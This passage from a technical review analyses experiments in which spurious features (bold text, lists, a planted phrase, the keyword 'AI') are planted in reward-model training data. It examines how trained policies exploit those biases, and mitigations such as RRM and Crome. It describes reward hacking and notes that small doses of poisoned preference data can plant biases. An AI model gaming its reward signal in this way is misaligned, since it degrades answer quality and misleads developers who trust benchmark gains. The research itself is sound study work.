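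In another test, a small sentiment classifier replaced the reward model. The classifier's output should depend on whether a review is positive, not on how long it is. The researchers raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% to zero. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly. The one-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the two-rewrite estimate didn't change.

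In both tests, Reber and colleagues planted the correlation in the test data and did not change the training data of the reward model or the classifier. The results show that rewriting twice can separate a feature from whatever happens to accompany it in a test set, but not how readily a reward model learns a planted feature.

The choice of estimate also matters for real reward models. For several leading models, the naive estimate of length's effect was much larger than the two-rewrite estimate. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may come mainly from naive evaluation.

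Length is hard to measure with their method, however. In one example, an informal answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a second rewrite that shortened it again scored 0.163. Extra length seems to add 0.040 when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when it is compared with the second rewrite. But the second rewrite still contains explanations that the original lacked, so it didn't fully undo the first. When this happens, the two rewrites differ too little in length, and the method may underestimate the reward for length.

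Some features can't sensibly be changed. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them. They checked samples by eye and avoided datasets in which the feature wasn't well defined. For a planted phrase or bold text, exact deletion is simpler and avoids these problems.

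### The effect of each dose

Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four GPT-4-rated responses from different language models. They sampled two pairs of responses per prompt and deleted every pair in which either response had one of the patterns under study, which left 71,600 pairs.

They then added planted pairs, in which the preferred response contained the pattern and the rejected one was an altered version without it. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the combined data for one pass, with 128 pairs in each batch, and tested each pattern on 200 responses. The table shows how often the version with the pattern got the higher reward when they planted one pattern at a time.

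| Planted pairs as a share of the dataset | Approximate number | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, a batch contained about one planted pair on average. At 0.14%, there was about one in every five or six batches.

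With 200 test responses, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 7 points either way. Near 88%, the standard error is 2.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two table entries is roughly 4 to 5 points, if we treat the two tests as independent.

By that standard, 100 list pairs clearly had an effect, since the win rate rose by more than 20 points. The 3.5-point rise from 100 bold pairs is well within the noise, and even 250 pairs raised the win rate by less than two standard errors. The jump for bold between 250 and 500 pairs is far too large to come from the choice of test responses. But these standard errors don't cover variation between training runs. Training again on the same pairs in a different order might give different win rates, and the table has only one result for each dose,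 so it would be rash to conclude that bold has a threshold between 250 and 500 pairs.

For lists, most of the effect came from the first 100 pairs. Part of the flattening could be an artefact of the win rate, which can't exceed 100% however large the bonus becomes. The average difference in reward between the two versions has no such cap. If that difference follows a bell curve across responses, a win rate of 71.5% corresponds to an average of 0.57 standard deviations, and 79.5% to 0.82, so ten times as many pairs increased the average by less than half. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a perfectly reliable feature's weight grows without limit but more and more slowly.

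Zhang and colleagues also planted both patterns in the same dataset. The preference for bold tended to dominate when they used equal amounts, so they used twice as many list pairs (1.40%) as bold pairs (0.70%). The bold version won 83% of the time and the list version 80%, close to the 88% and 79.5% that the same amounts produced separately. The reward model could therefore acquire both biases at once, and planting one did little, if anything, to weaken the other.

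### Why bold started above 50%

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why bold has a 57.5% win rate without planted pairs. It may be chance, but there are reasons to expect some preference for bold to survive the filtering.

Deleting the bold examples removes the evidence that bold goes with better answers, but it doesn't teach the reward model that bold is irrelevant. In the one-feature calculation, a prevalence of zero leaves the weight at its initial value.

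A reward model built from a language model may already favor a feature before any data is planted. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used bold in 54% of its answers to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, so it had already learned to associate bold with the kind of answer it should give. That can't fully explain any bias toward bold, though, because the same model used lists even more often, in 68% of its answers, and the baseline win rate for lists was almost exactly 50%.

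The reward model may also have learned a preference from the remaining pairs that extends to bold. For example, if raters favored answers with clear headings or emphatic wording, the model could score bold text higher because it represents bold internally in a similar way to those features. Reducing the weight on bold to zero would require training pairs in which the bold response loses as often as it wins.

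### Why so few pairs were enough

Each planted pair taught the reward model an unusual amount about the pattern. The rejected response was an altered version of the chosen one, so quality did little to predict the label, and rewarding the pattern was almost the only way to lower the loss on these pairs. Liu and colleagues added their phrase to ordinary pairs, where quality also helped predict the label, so each pair taught the reward model less about the phrase.

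The filtering also made planting easier, because it left no other pairs that contradicted the planted ones. In the unfiltered UltraFeedback data, 34% of chosen responses and 23% of rejected ones contain a list. If lists appeared independently in the two responses, 71,600 such pairs would include about 18,800 with a list only in the chosen response and about 11,000 with a list only in the rejected one. If lists were the only feature, their best weight would be $\ln(18{,}800/11{,}000)$, or about 0.53, and adding 500 planted pairs would raise it only to 0.56. Responses to the same prompt probably resemble each other in format, so the real counts would be lower, but still far above 500.

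A dose of less than 1% can therefore create a strong bias toward a pattern that is otherwise absent from the data. The same dose might not have much effect on a pattern that is already common. A rare fixed phrase is closer than a list to a pattern that has been filtered out of the data.

The planted pairs would barely show up in standard training statistics. At a dose of 0.70%, a reward model that goes from guessing on these pairs to predicting all of them correctly improves its overall training accuracy by 0.35 percentage points and lowers its average loss by at most $0.007\times\ln 2$, or about 0.005. The bonus would not affect accuracy on held-out pairs without the pattern. Anyone who can contribute preference data could in principle introduce such a bias deliberately, so developers also have a security reason to check where their data come from.

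Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of planted data on only one model, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the numbers may differ for larger or newer models. However, better judgement of quality would offer little protection against training pairs that differ only in the planted pattern.

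## Does the optimised policy exploit the feature?

Policies trained against a biased reward model usually produce the feature more often, but in the published experiments the increase ranges from about 4 to about 80 percentage points. The size of the increase depends heavily on how common the feature was at the start, how weak the KL penalty was, and whether the policy's better answers already tended to contain it.

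### What the optimum predicts

Suppose the reward model adds $w$ to the score of any response with the feature and gives it $s(x,y)$ for everything else. The exact solution given earlier, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, then multiplies the probability of every response with the feature by an extra $e^{w/\beta}$. Summing over the responses with the feature, and dividing by the sum over those without it, gives the feature's odds under the optimal policy:

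$$\text{new odds}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times e^{w/\beta}\times\frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the starting model's responses that have the feature, $A_1$ is the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over those responses, and $A_0$ is the same average over the rest. If the feature is independent of the rest of the reward, $A_1=A_0$ and optimisation multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by exactly $e^{w/\beta}$.

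The table uses $w=\ln 4$, the best weight for a feature with 80% reliability.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses, starting from 5% | Share, starting from 0.37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 46% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the optimal policy almost always uses the feature, however rare it was. But the value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

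The ratio $A_1/A_0$ matters when the feature is not independent of quality. If the rest of the reward follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, but averages $d$ points higher in responses with the feature, the odds are multiplied by $e^{(w+d)/\beta}$. A feature can therefore become more common even if the reward model gives it no bonus, or a penalty smaller than $d$, because the policy's better answers tend to have it.

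### Best-of-N with a finite bonus

If each response has the feature with probability $a$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples has it is $1-(1-a)^N$. With $a = 0.05$, this gives the 34% and 96% quoted earlier for 8 and 64 samples. These are upper limits on how often the selected response has the feature, because a response with the feature may not always beat one without it.

A real reward model also scores other properties, so a response without the feature can still outscore one that has it. The middle column below applies if the rest of the reward follows a bell curve and the bonus for the feature equals one standard deviation of that curve.

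| Samples | Reward model ignores the feature | Bonus of one standard deviation | Feature always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 64 | 5% | 29% | 96% |

Samples for the same prompt also tend to resemble each other. If 5% of prompts always produce a list and the others never do, the overall rate of lists is 5%, but best-of-N can't change it.

Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-N on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four reward models. The baseline was trained on data without bold or lists, and the other three were trained on the same data plus planted pairs. The share of selected responses with either format rose as N increased under all four. For the reward model with both formats planted, bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

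These increases are small. If samples were independent, choosing a response with the feature whenever one was available would give 67% for bold and 82% for lists with only two samples per prompt. So either the reward model often favoured responses for other reasons, or the samples for a prompt often all had the same format. The starting rates are also about 10 points below the 54% and 68% that the same paper reports for this model on AlpacaEval. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which could come from different sampling settings or prompts. Since the gap is at least as large as the effect of best-of-N, only comparisons within one set-up are informative.

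### Bold text and lists after training

In their first training experiment, Zhang and colleagues again started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran DPO for two passes with $\beta=0.1$ on the best and worst of five samples for each of 59,000 prompts, once for each of four reward models:

- the baseline
- the baseline data plus 1.4% planted bold pairs
- the baseline data plus 1.4% planted list pairs
- the baseline data plus 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs

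All four policies used both formats more than the starting model did. Planting bold in the reward model's training data led to a policy that used more bold than the policy trained with the baseline reward model, and planting both formats led to more of both. The paper gives these results only as points on a chart, with one run for each reward model.

Zhang and colleagues next started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used both formats less and had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They compared three training methods, using the reward model with both formats planted. Offline DPO sampled from the starting model once, for all 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and sampled from the latest policy in each round. PPO also trained on fresh samples, with a KL weight that started at 0.01.

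The last column shows how often each policy beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and an adjustment for length.

| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Other group's iterative DPO, nothing planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
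| Other group's PPO, nothing planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

The policies improved on the benchmark while picking up the formats, so a developer watching only the win rate would have seen a successful run. Part of the improvement may come from the formatting. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed in bold text, it preferred the bold version 80% of the time and the plain one 1% of the time, with ties for the rest. Adjusting for length doesn't remove that preference.

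Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of lists by only 3.4, although the reward model preferred the two formats about equally often in the twin tests. The factor for bold is very imprecise because 0.37% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is only 3 responses. Lists may also have increased less because many questions don't suit them, while almost any answer can include bold text.

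### What planting accounts for

The last two rows of the table make it hard to attribute the whole rise to planting. Other groups trained the policies in those rows from the same starting model with similar settings, but used reward models trained on larger datasets with no planted pairs. The unplanted reward model led to more bold than the planted one under iterative DPO (41.5% against 26.9%), and the unplanted one also led to more lists under PPO. The planted reward model led to more of the feature in only two of the four comparisons.

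Ordinary preference data can evidently teach a reward model the same biases. The data behind the outside runs had its own format biases, so those runs don't show what would have happened without planting. The right control would be a policy trained from the same starting model, by the same method, against the baseline reward model. Zhang and colleagues report runs from Llama-3-8B-SFT with less planted data, but none against the baseline reward model.

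Their first experiment does include that control, and it is the better evidence that planting changed the policies. But both formats also became more common under the baseline reward model, and its slight bias toward bold in the twin tests could explain part of that increase. The $A_1/A_0$ term is another possible explanation, and it also applies to lists, for which the twin tests found almost no bias. If the policy's more thorough answers usually contain lists, training it with a reward model that rewards only thoroughness will make lists more common.

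### Why fresh samples can raise the feature further

In offline DPO, all the training pairs come from the starting model. Training can make a feature more common only through prompts where some of the five samples have it and others don't. Bold text started at a rate of 0.37%, so if samples are independent, at least one of the five would have it for about 1.8% of prompts, or some 1,100 of the 60,000. Lists started at 27%, so almost 80% of prompts would have some samples with lists and some without. This fits the results, in which offline DPO raised lists by 18 points and bold by only 4.

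Iterative DPO starts with the same shortage of bold responses. In the first round, about 370 of 20,000 prompts would have a bold response among the five. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy after this round was about as biased as the offline one, which used bold in 4.2% of responses. At that rate, about 19% of prompts in the next round, or close to 3,900 of 20,000, would have at least one bold response. The reward model then has more bold responses to pick, which increases the policy's use of bold again. Adding more samples from the starting model doesn't have this effect, and the offline policy was no more biased after 60,000 prompts than the iterative one was after 20,000.

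The comparison doesn't isolate fresh samples, however. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty in the third round measured distance from the second round's policy, not from the starting model. If each round reached its optimum, three rounds would give

$$\pi_3\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{3r/\beta}$$

which is the same as one round with a third of the penalty. A bonus that multiplies the odds by 4 in one round would multiply them by 64 in three. PPO had a weaker penalty too, with a KL weight a tenth of the one in DPO, although the two weights aren't directly comparable, because this form of DPO uses only the order of the scores and not their size. A cleaner test would keep the reference model and the penalty fixed and change only where the samples come from.

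Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt at this with biases that nobody had planted. The researchers used responses from an earlier training run to build examples against the exploits they had found, retrained the reward model, and reran policy training. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set, but the policy still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. Removing one known bias therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve in quality rather than find another exploit.

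### Producing the feature and selecting it

A policy has learned to exploit a feature if it produces the feature more often when sampled once, without a reward model. Best-of-N sampling changes which response the user sees but does not change the policy. In some best-of-N tests, including one by Liu and colleagues, the experimenters add the planted phrase to some of the sampled responses before scoring them. If the phrase then appears more often in the selected responses, this is evidence only that the reward model relies on it, since the policy may never write the phrase on its own.

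Even a real rise in the feature after policy training doesn't prove that the reward model rewards the feature itself, because the policy's better answers may also be the ones that contain it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created this correlation deliberately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you": helpful, safe answers that mention "AI", and unhelpful or harmful ones that don't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

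The keyword "AI" appeared only in the chosen response in 41.2% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12%, giving a prevalence of 41% and a reliability of 99.7%. Chosen responses had the keyword more often because the better answers contained it. When both responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword. In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the response with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and the average difference across all pairs was 0.61 points. Training the policy with PPO or DPO raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%, while the maximum possible was 97%, the chance that at least one of 16 independent samples contains "AI". The PPO result is expected at the optimum, because $\beta$ was only 0.001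 and a bonus of 0.61 would multiply the odds of "AI" appearing by $e^{610}$.

In that experiment, the reward model's bias and the policy's own association of the keyword with quality both raise the rate. Hahm and colleagues separated the two effects with further tests.

Hahm and colleagues first kept the altered policy and replaced the reward model with four independent ones, including Skywork-Reward. All four scored responses without "AI" higher when content was similar, yet best-of-N with each of them still made the keyword more frequent. In the notation above, $w$ was negative but $d$ was large enough to outweigh it. When they weakened the link between the keyword and quality, so that answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 with a reward model trained on the new policy's responses raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the difference in quality was negligible,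 the rate did not rise.

They then kept the biased preference data and replaced the policy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and used best-of-N with an independent reward model to check that better answers did not tend to contain "AI". They trained new reward models, initialised from these two models, on the biased pairs and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, Qwen3-4B used "AI" in 21.4% of responses, up from 10.0% before training, and Llama-3.2-3B in 15.0%, up from 11.0%.

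This last test is closest to the usual planted experiment, and its effects are far smaller than the rise to 100%. If each rate comes from 500 responses, as in the main evaluation, the rise is about five standard errors for Qwen3-4B and just under two for Llama-3.2-3B, so the Llama result could be due to chance. Hahm and colleagues don't report a PPO run on these models with an unbiased reward model, so it's unclear how much the keyword rate would have risen anyway.

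Hahm and colleagues also retrained the altered policy's reward model over five rounds, adding new preference data from the best policy each time. Use of the keyword still rose quickly in the first three rounds, but its growth had slowed greatly by the fifth. Nearly every response from the improved policies contained "AI", so most new pairs had it on both sides and gave no information about it. This lowered the keyword's prevalence, meaning the share of pairs that differed in it, without making it less reliable. In the one-feature calculation, lower prevalence only slows learning or gives regularisation more effect, and in this experiment the policy's win rate also improved more slowly.

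### A known bonus added to a model judge

Researchers can skip the reward model's training and add the bias by hand. The size of the bonus is then known exactly, so the experiment measures only how the policy responds to it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a model judge, Qwen3.5-27B, that scores responses against a written list of criteria, or rubric. A second copy of the judge checks for one target feature, and the policy's reward is

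$$r=r_{\text{rubric}}+\alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself and a fixed structure. The policy began exploiting the bonus in six of the eight combinations, but at very different times. They dated the onset by the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap reaches the required size when the feature appears in roughly 16% to 24% of all responses.

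| Dataset | Feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | none | not reported |
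| HealthBench | Fixed structure | none | not reported |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses, so rewarding success discouraged it. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that policies learn a bias sooner when it is associated with success. This is plausible and matches the role of $d$ in the formula for the optimum, but the evidence comes from only six runs. The order is also imperfect, since VerInstruct's particular words had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

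The researchers suggest that in the two combinations without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the available steps. The optimum formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that training can find every possible response. In plain policy-gradient training of a single feature, the expected update to its log-odds is proportional to $w\,a(1-a)$. This update is 250 times smaller at a rate of 0.1% than at 50%, so a rare feature can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. GRPO reduces this effect by rescaling the rewards within each group, but a group in which no response has the feature still provides no signal about it.

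Once exploitation began, the feature's rate rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one where the feature was a fixed structure. Qwen3-4B produced that structure in 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features, and this difficulty limits how fully a policy can exploit it.

The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. On VerInstruct, the fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the bonus. They attribute this to the structure being hard to write, but GRPO's scaling could also be responsible. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so once the bonus accounts for most of that spread, a larger bonus barely changes the updates.

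Exploiting the features reduced quality. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise and 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words. The VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of following instructions. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a model, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge gives higher scores to some of the patterns the policy had learned to exploit.

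## Can rearranged or rewritten training pairs remove the feature?

A reward model relies less on a planted feature if its training data also contain pairs in which the feature doesn't predict the winner. Researchers have built such pairs by matching responses with different prompts, by having a language model rewrite responses, and by changing only the feature and labelling the two versions a tie. In experiments, these pairs reduced the reliance but didn't eliminate it. The experiments didn't measure whether a policy trained with the reward model produces the feature less often.

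### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' robust reward model (RRM) builds on the causal diagram described earlier, in which only quality depends on the prompt. Replacing only the losing response in a pair changes the artefact but not the label, while moving both responses to an unrelated prompt changes the label but not the artefact.

Suppose a good answer to a question about baking bread opens with "Sure, here is the response:". If the question is instead about tax law, that answer is as useless as any other off-topic answer. When the training data label it a tie with an off-topic answer that lacks the phrase, a reward model that gives extra credit for the phrase has a higher loss.

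To build such pairs, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice and match each prompt with the responses from two other examples. Each prompt then has its own chosen and rejected responses plus four from other examples. These six responses form 15 pairs, one of which was already in the data.

| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Own chosen and own rejected | 1 | Original label |
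| One own and one borrowed | 8 | Own response wins |
| Two borrowed | 6 | Tie |

A prompt's own rejected response is ranked above even a response that raters chose for another prompt. Liu and colleagues justify this ranking by assuming the rejected response is still an acceptable answer, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

Adding 14 pairs per original would turn 700,000 pairs into more than 10 million, and most of the new ones are easy because a borrowed response is usually off topic. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on a random half of the added pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. For example, they kept a tie if the model gave either response at least a 70% chance of winning. They kept roughly a third of the pairs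 they checked, which made 2.4 million examples together with the original data.

### Dilution of a planted phrase

Liu and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal link from the artefact to the label. Counting the pairs gives a weaker result for a planted phrase, though this count is not in their paper.

Suppose the phrase appears in 10% of chosen responses and no rejected ones. The table shows how many discordant pairs each original pair contributes on average, before any filtering. Two chosen responses from different examples are discordant with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. A tie counts as half a win for each side, because its target probability is 50%.

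| Pairs | Phrase only in winner | Phrase only in loser |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.10 | 0 |
| Own chosen beats borrowed chosen (2 pairs) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Own chosen beats borrowed rejected (2 pairs) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Own rejected beats borrowed chosen (2 pairs) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Own rejected beats borrowed rejected (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 |
| Ties (6 pairs) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Total** | **0.77** | **0.67** |

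Without the ties, the totals are 0.48 and 0.38, so the phrase's reliability falls from 100% to 55.8%, or to 53.5% with the ties. For a reward model whose only input is the phrase, the best weight falls from unlimited to 0.23 without the ties or 0.14 with them. That is a large improvement, but the added pairs are exactly balanced, so they only make the surplus of 0.10 from the original data a smaller share of the total and can't cancel it.

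The filter may not only dilute the phrase's association with winning but, if it discards enough pairs, cancel or reverse it. An ordinary reward model that has learned to favor the phrase will already predict the right winner in most pairs where the winner has it, so the filter discards many of these and keeps more of the pairs where the loser has it. A similar reversal seems to have happened with length in the unaltered data. Chosen responses were longer than rejected ones on average in the original dataset but shorter in the filtered one, which balanced pairs alone couldn't have caused. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appears in chosen and rejected responses after filtering.

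The count also doesn't account for the reward model's ability to detect off-topic responses. Once the model scores on-topic responses much higher, the eight pairs with one borrowed response have almost no loss left and barely affect the phrase's weight. That leaves the original pairs and the ties, which together give totals of 0.39 and 0.29 and a best weight of 0.30. Without the ties, the weight would again have no limit, so in an accurate reward model the ties would be nearly the only thing limiting it.

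Even with the ties, a flexible reward model could give the phrase a bonus only in responses that fit the prompt. None of the 14 added pairs compares two on-topic responses, so none of them rules out such a bonus, and in the original pairs the bonus always favors the winner. The proof of Proposition 3.2 relies on the independence built into the added pairs and doesn't address the correlation that remains in the original ones. This matters because best-of-N and policy training mostly compare on-topic responses. Whether a real reward model learns such a bonus would have to be tested.

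### The test with a planted phrase

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary and a robust reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model from 2024. The training data for both had the phrase planted in about 10% of chosen responses. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it for each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, put the phrase in front of a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the samples, and used each reward model to pick the best response.

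The robust reward model selected responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary one did. A reward model that ignores the phrase would select such responses at about the rate at which the researchers inserted it, while one that always prefers the phrase would reach the best-of-N ceiling calculated earlier. The paper shows the rates only in a chart and doesn't test whether the robust model's rate differs from the insertion rate.

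In a second experiment, the researchers put 10% of chosen responses entirely in bold and then added an emoji to the end of 10%. They tested only the emoji, again by adding it to random samples, and the robust reward model again selected those samples less often. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method corrected both biases at once.

Inserting the phrase at random is a good way to measure reliance, because it rules out any link between the phrase and the quality of the samples. But Liu and colleagues did not measure whether policies exploited the phrase, since their DPO policies used reward models trained on the unaltered data. They also did not repeat the phrase test without the ties or without the filter, which would have shown which part of the method reduced the reliance.

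The method covers only artefacts that depend on the responses alone, such as a fixed phrase, which stays the same under any prompt. It doesn't cover repeating the user's keywords, because a response moved to another prompt no longer repeats them. The moved response loses this feature along with its relevance, so the added pairs contain no evidence against rewarding the feature.

The added pairs can teach the reward model to ignore real qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as safety. If one borrowed response is safe and the other dangerous, the pair is still labeled a tie. And because a prompt's own response always beats a borrowed one, an unsafe rejected response can be labeled the winner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest checking the added pairs with a safety model or with AI feedback based on written rules, but leave this to future work.

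### Effects on ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With no planted feature, the results for Gemma-2-9b-it were:

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Most of the gain comes from Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning got worse because artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. That may explain why reasoning had little room to improve, but not why its accuracy fell by four points. Reasoning also fell with the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it, from 72.30% to 70.08%, while the average rose from 71.01% to 72.25%.

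The policies improved more than these accuracies would suggest. After DPO, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.46% on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained with RRM had 52.49%. Leaving out the ties lowered the RRM policy's win rate only to 51.73% and slightly raised its score on MT-Bench, another benchmark of chat quality. The ties therefore hardly mattered on ordinary data, but the calculation above suggests they would matter a great deal for a planted phrase.

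The comparison is also confounded by the amount of training, because both reward models trained for one pass over their data and RRM's dataset had more than three times as many examples. A control with the same number of examples but no borrowed responses would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

### Rewriting what makes an answer good

Most borrowed responses are obviously wrong for the prompt, so they teach little about the finer differences between good and bad answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model write closer comparisons. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

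1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, identifies the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance.
2. It makes the better answer worse in one attribute, or the worse answer better in one. Each rewrite forms a new preference pair with its original.
3. The researchers put pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

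If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores in a tie, the loss for that pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and for small differences it grows by about $\Delta^2/8$.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every attribute is either present or absent, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a real cause of quality doesn't change the spurious attributes. Real rewrites often violate the second assumption, since a clearer answer may also be longer. This is partly why Srivastava and colleagues use the unrelated questions. If clarity no longer matters under the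 new question, the accompanying difference in length shouldn't affect the score either.

The main experiments in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* don't include a feature planted in the training data, so they don't show how much Crome would reduce reliance on one. The rewritten pairs alone probably wouldn't help with a phrase that appears only in chosen responses. If the rewriter keeps the phrase when it makes a chosen response worse, both versions contain it and the reward model learns nothing about it from the pair. If the rewriter drops the phrase, only the preferred version contains it, which strengthens the bias. Improved versions of rejected responses normally wouldn't contain the phrase. Any correction would have to come from the ties, which have the same gap as in RRM because both answers are off topic.

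Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with their own version of RRM, training both on UltraFeedback. For pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the RewardBench results were:

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% |
| Chat Hard | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
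| Average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |

In this rerun, RRM improved reasoning and worsened safety, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The drop in reasoning they saw may therefore depend on the training data rather than the method.

Crome's higher accuracy isn't direct evidence that it relies less on irrelevant features. RRM only rearranges responses already in the data, while Gemini's rewrites add new information about what makes answers safe or correct. A reward model could learn this information and still favor those features as much as before.

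A more relevant test is reWordBench, which applies 23 changes to the test examples that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In the experiment that used the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT instead of Gemini, RRM's average accuracy was 82.5% on RewardBench and 64.7% on reWordBench, a drop of 17.9 points. Crome's accuracy dropped 17.3 points, from 85.2% to 67.9%, and the ordinary reward model's dropped 20.6 points. Crome was more accurate than RRM on both benchmarks, but its accuracy fell by almost as much.

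Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between two on-topic answers, which would close the gap described above. One kind pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself. In the other, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version with only the quality rewrites. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while matching the content gave the best on reWordBench. With both on-topic kinds, the rewriter may accidentally change an answer's quality, which would make the tie label wrong.

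### Ties that differ only in a known feature

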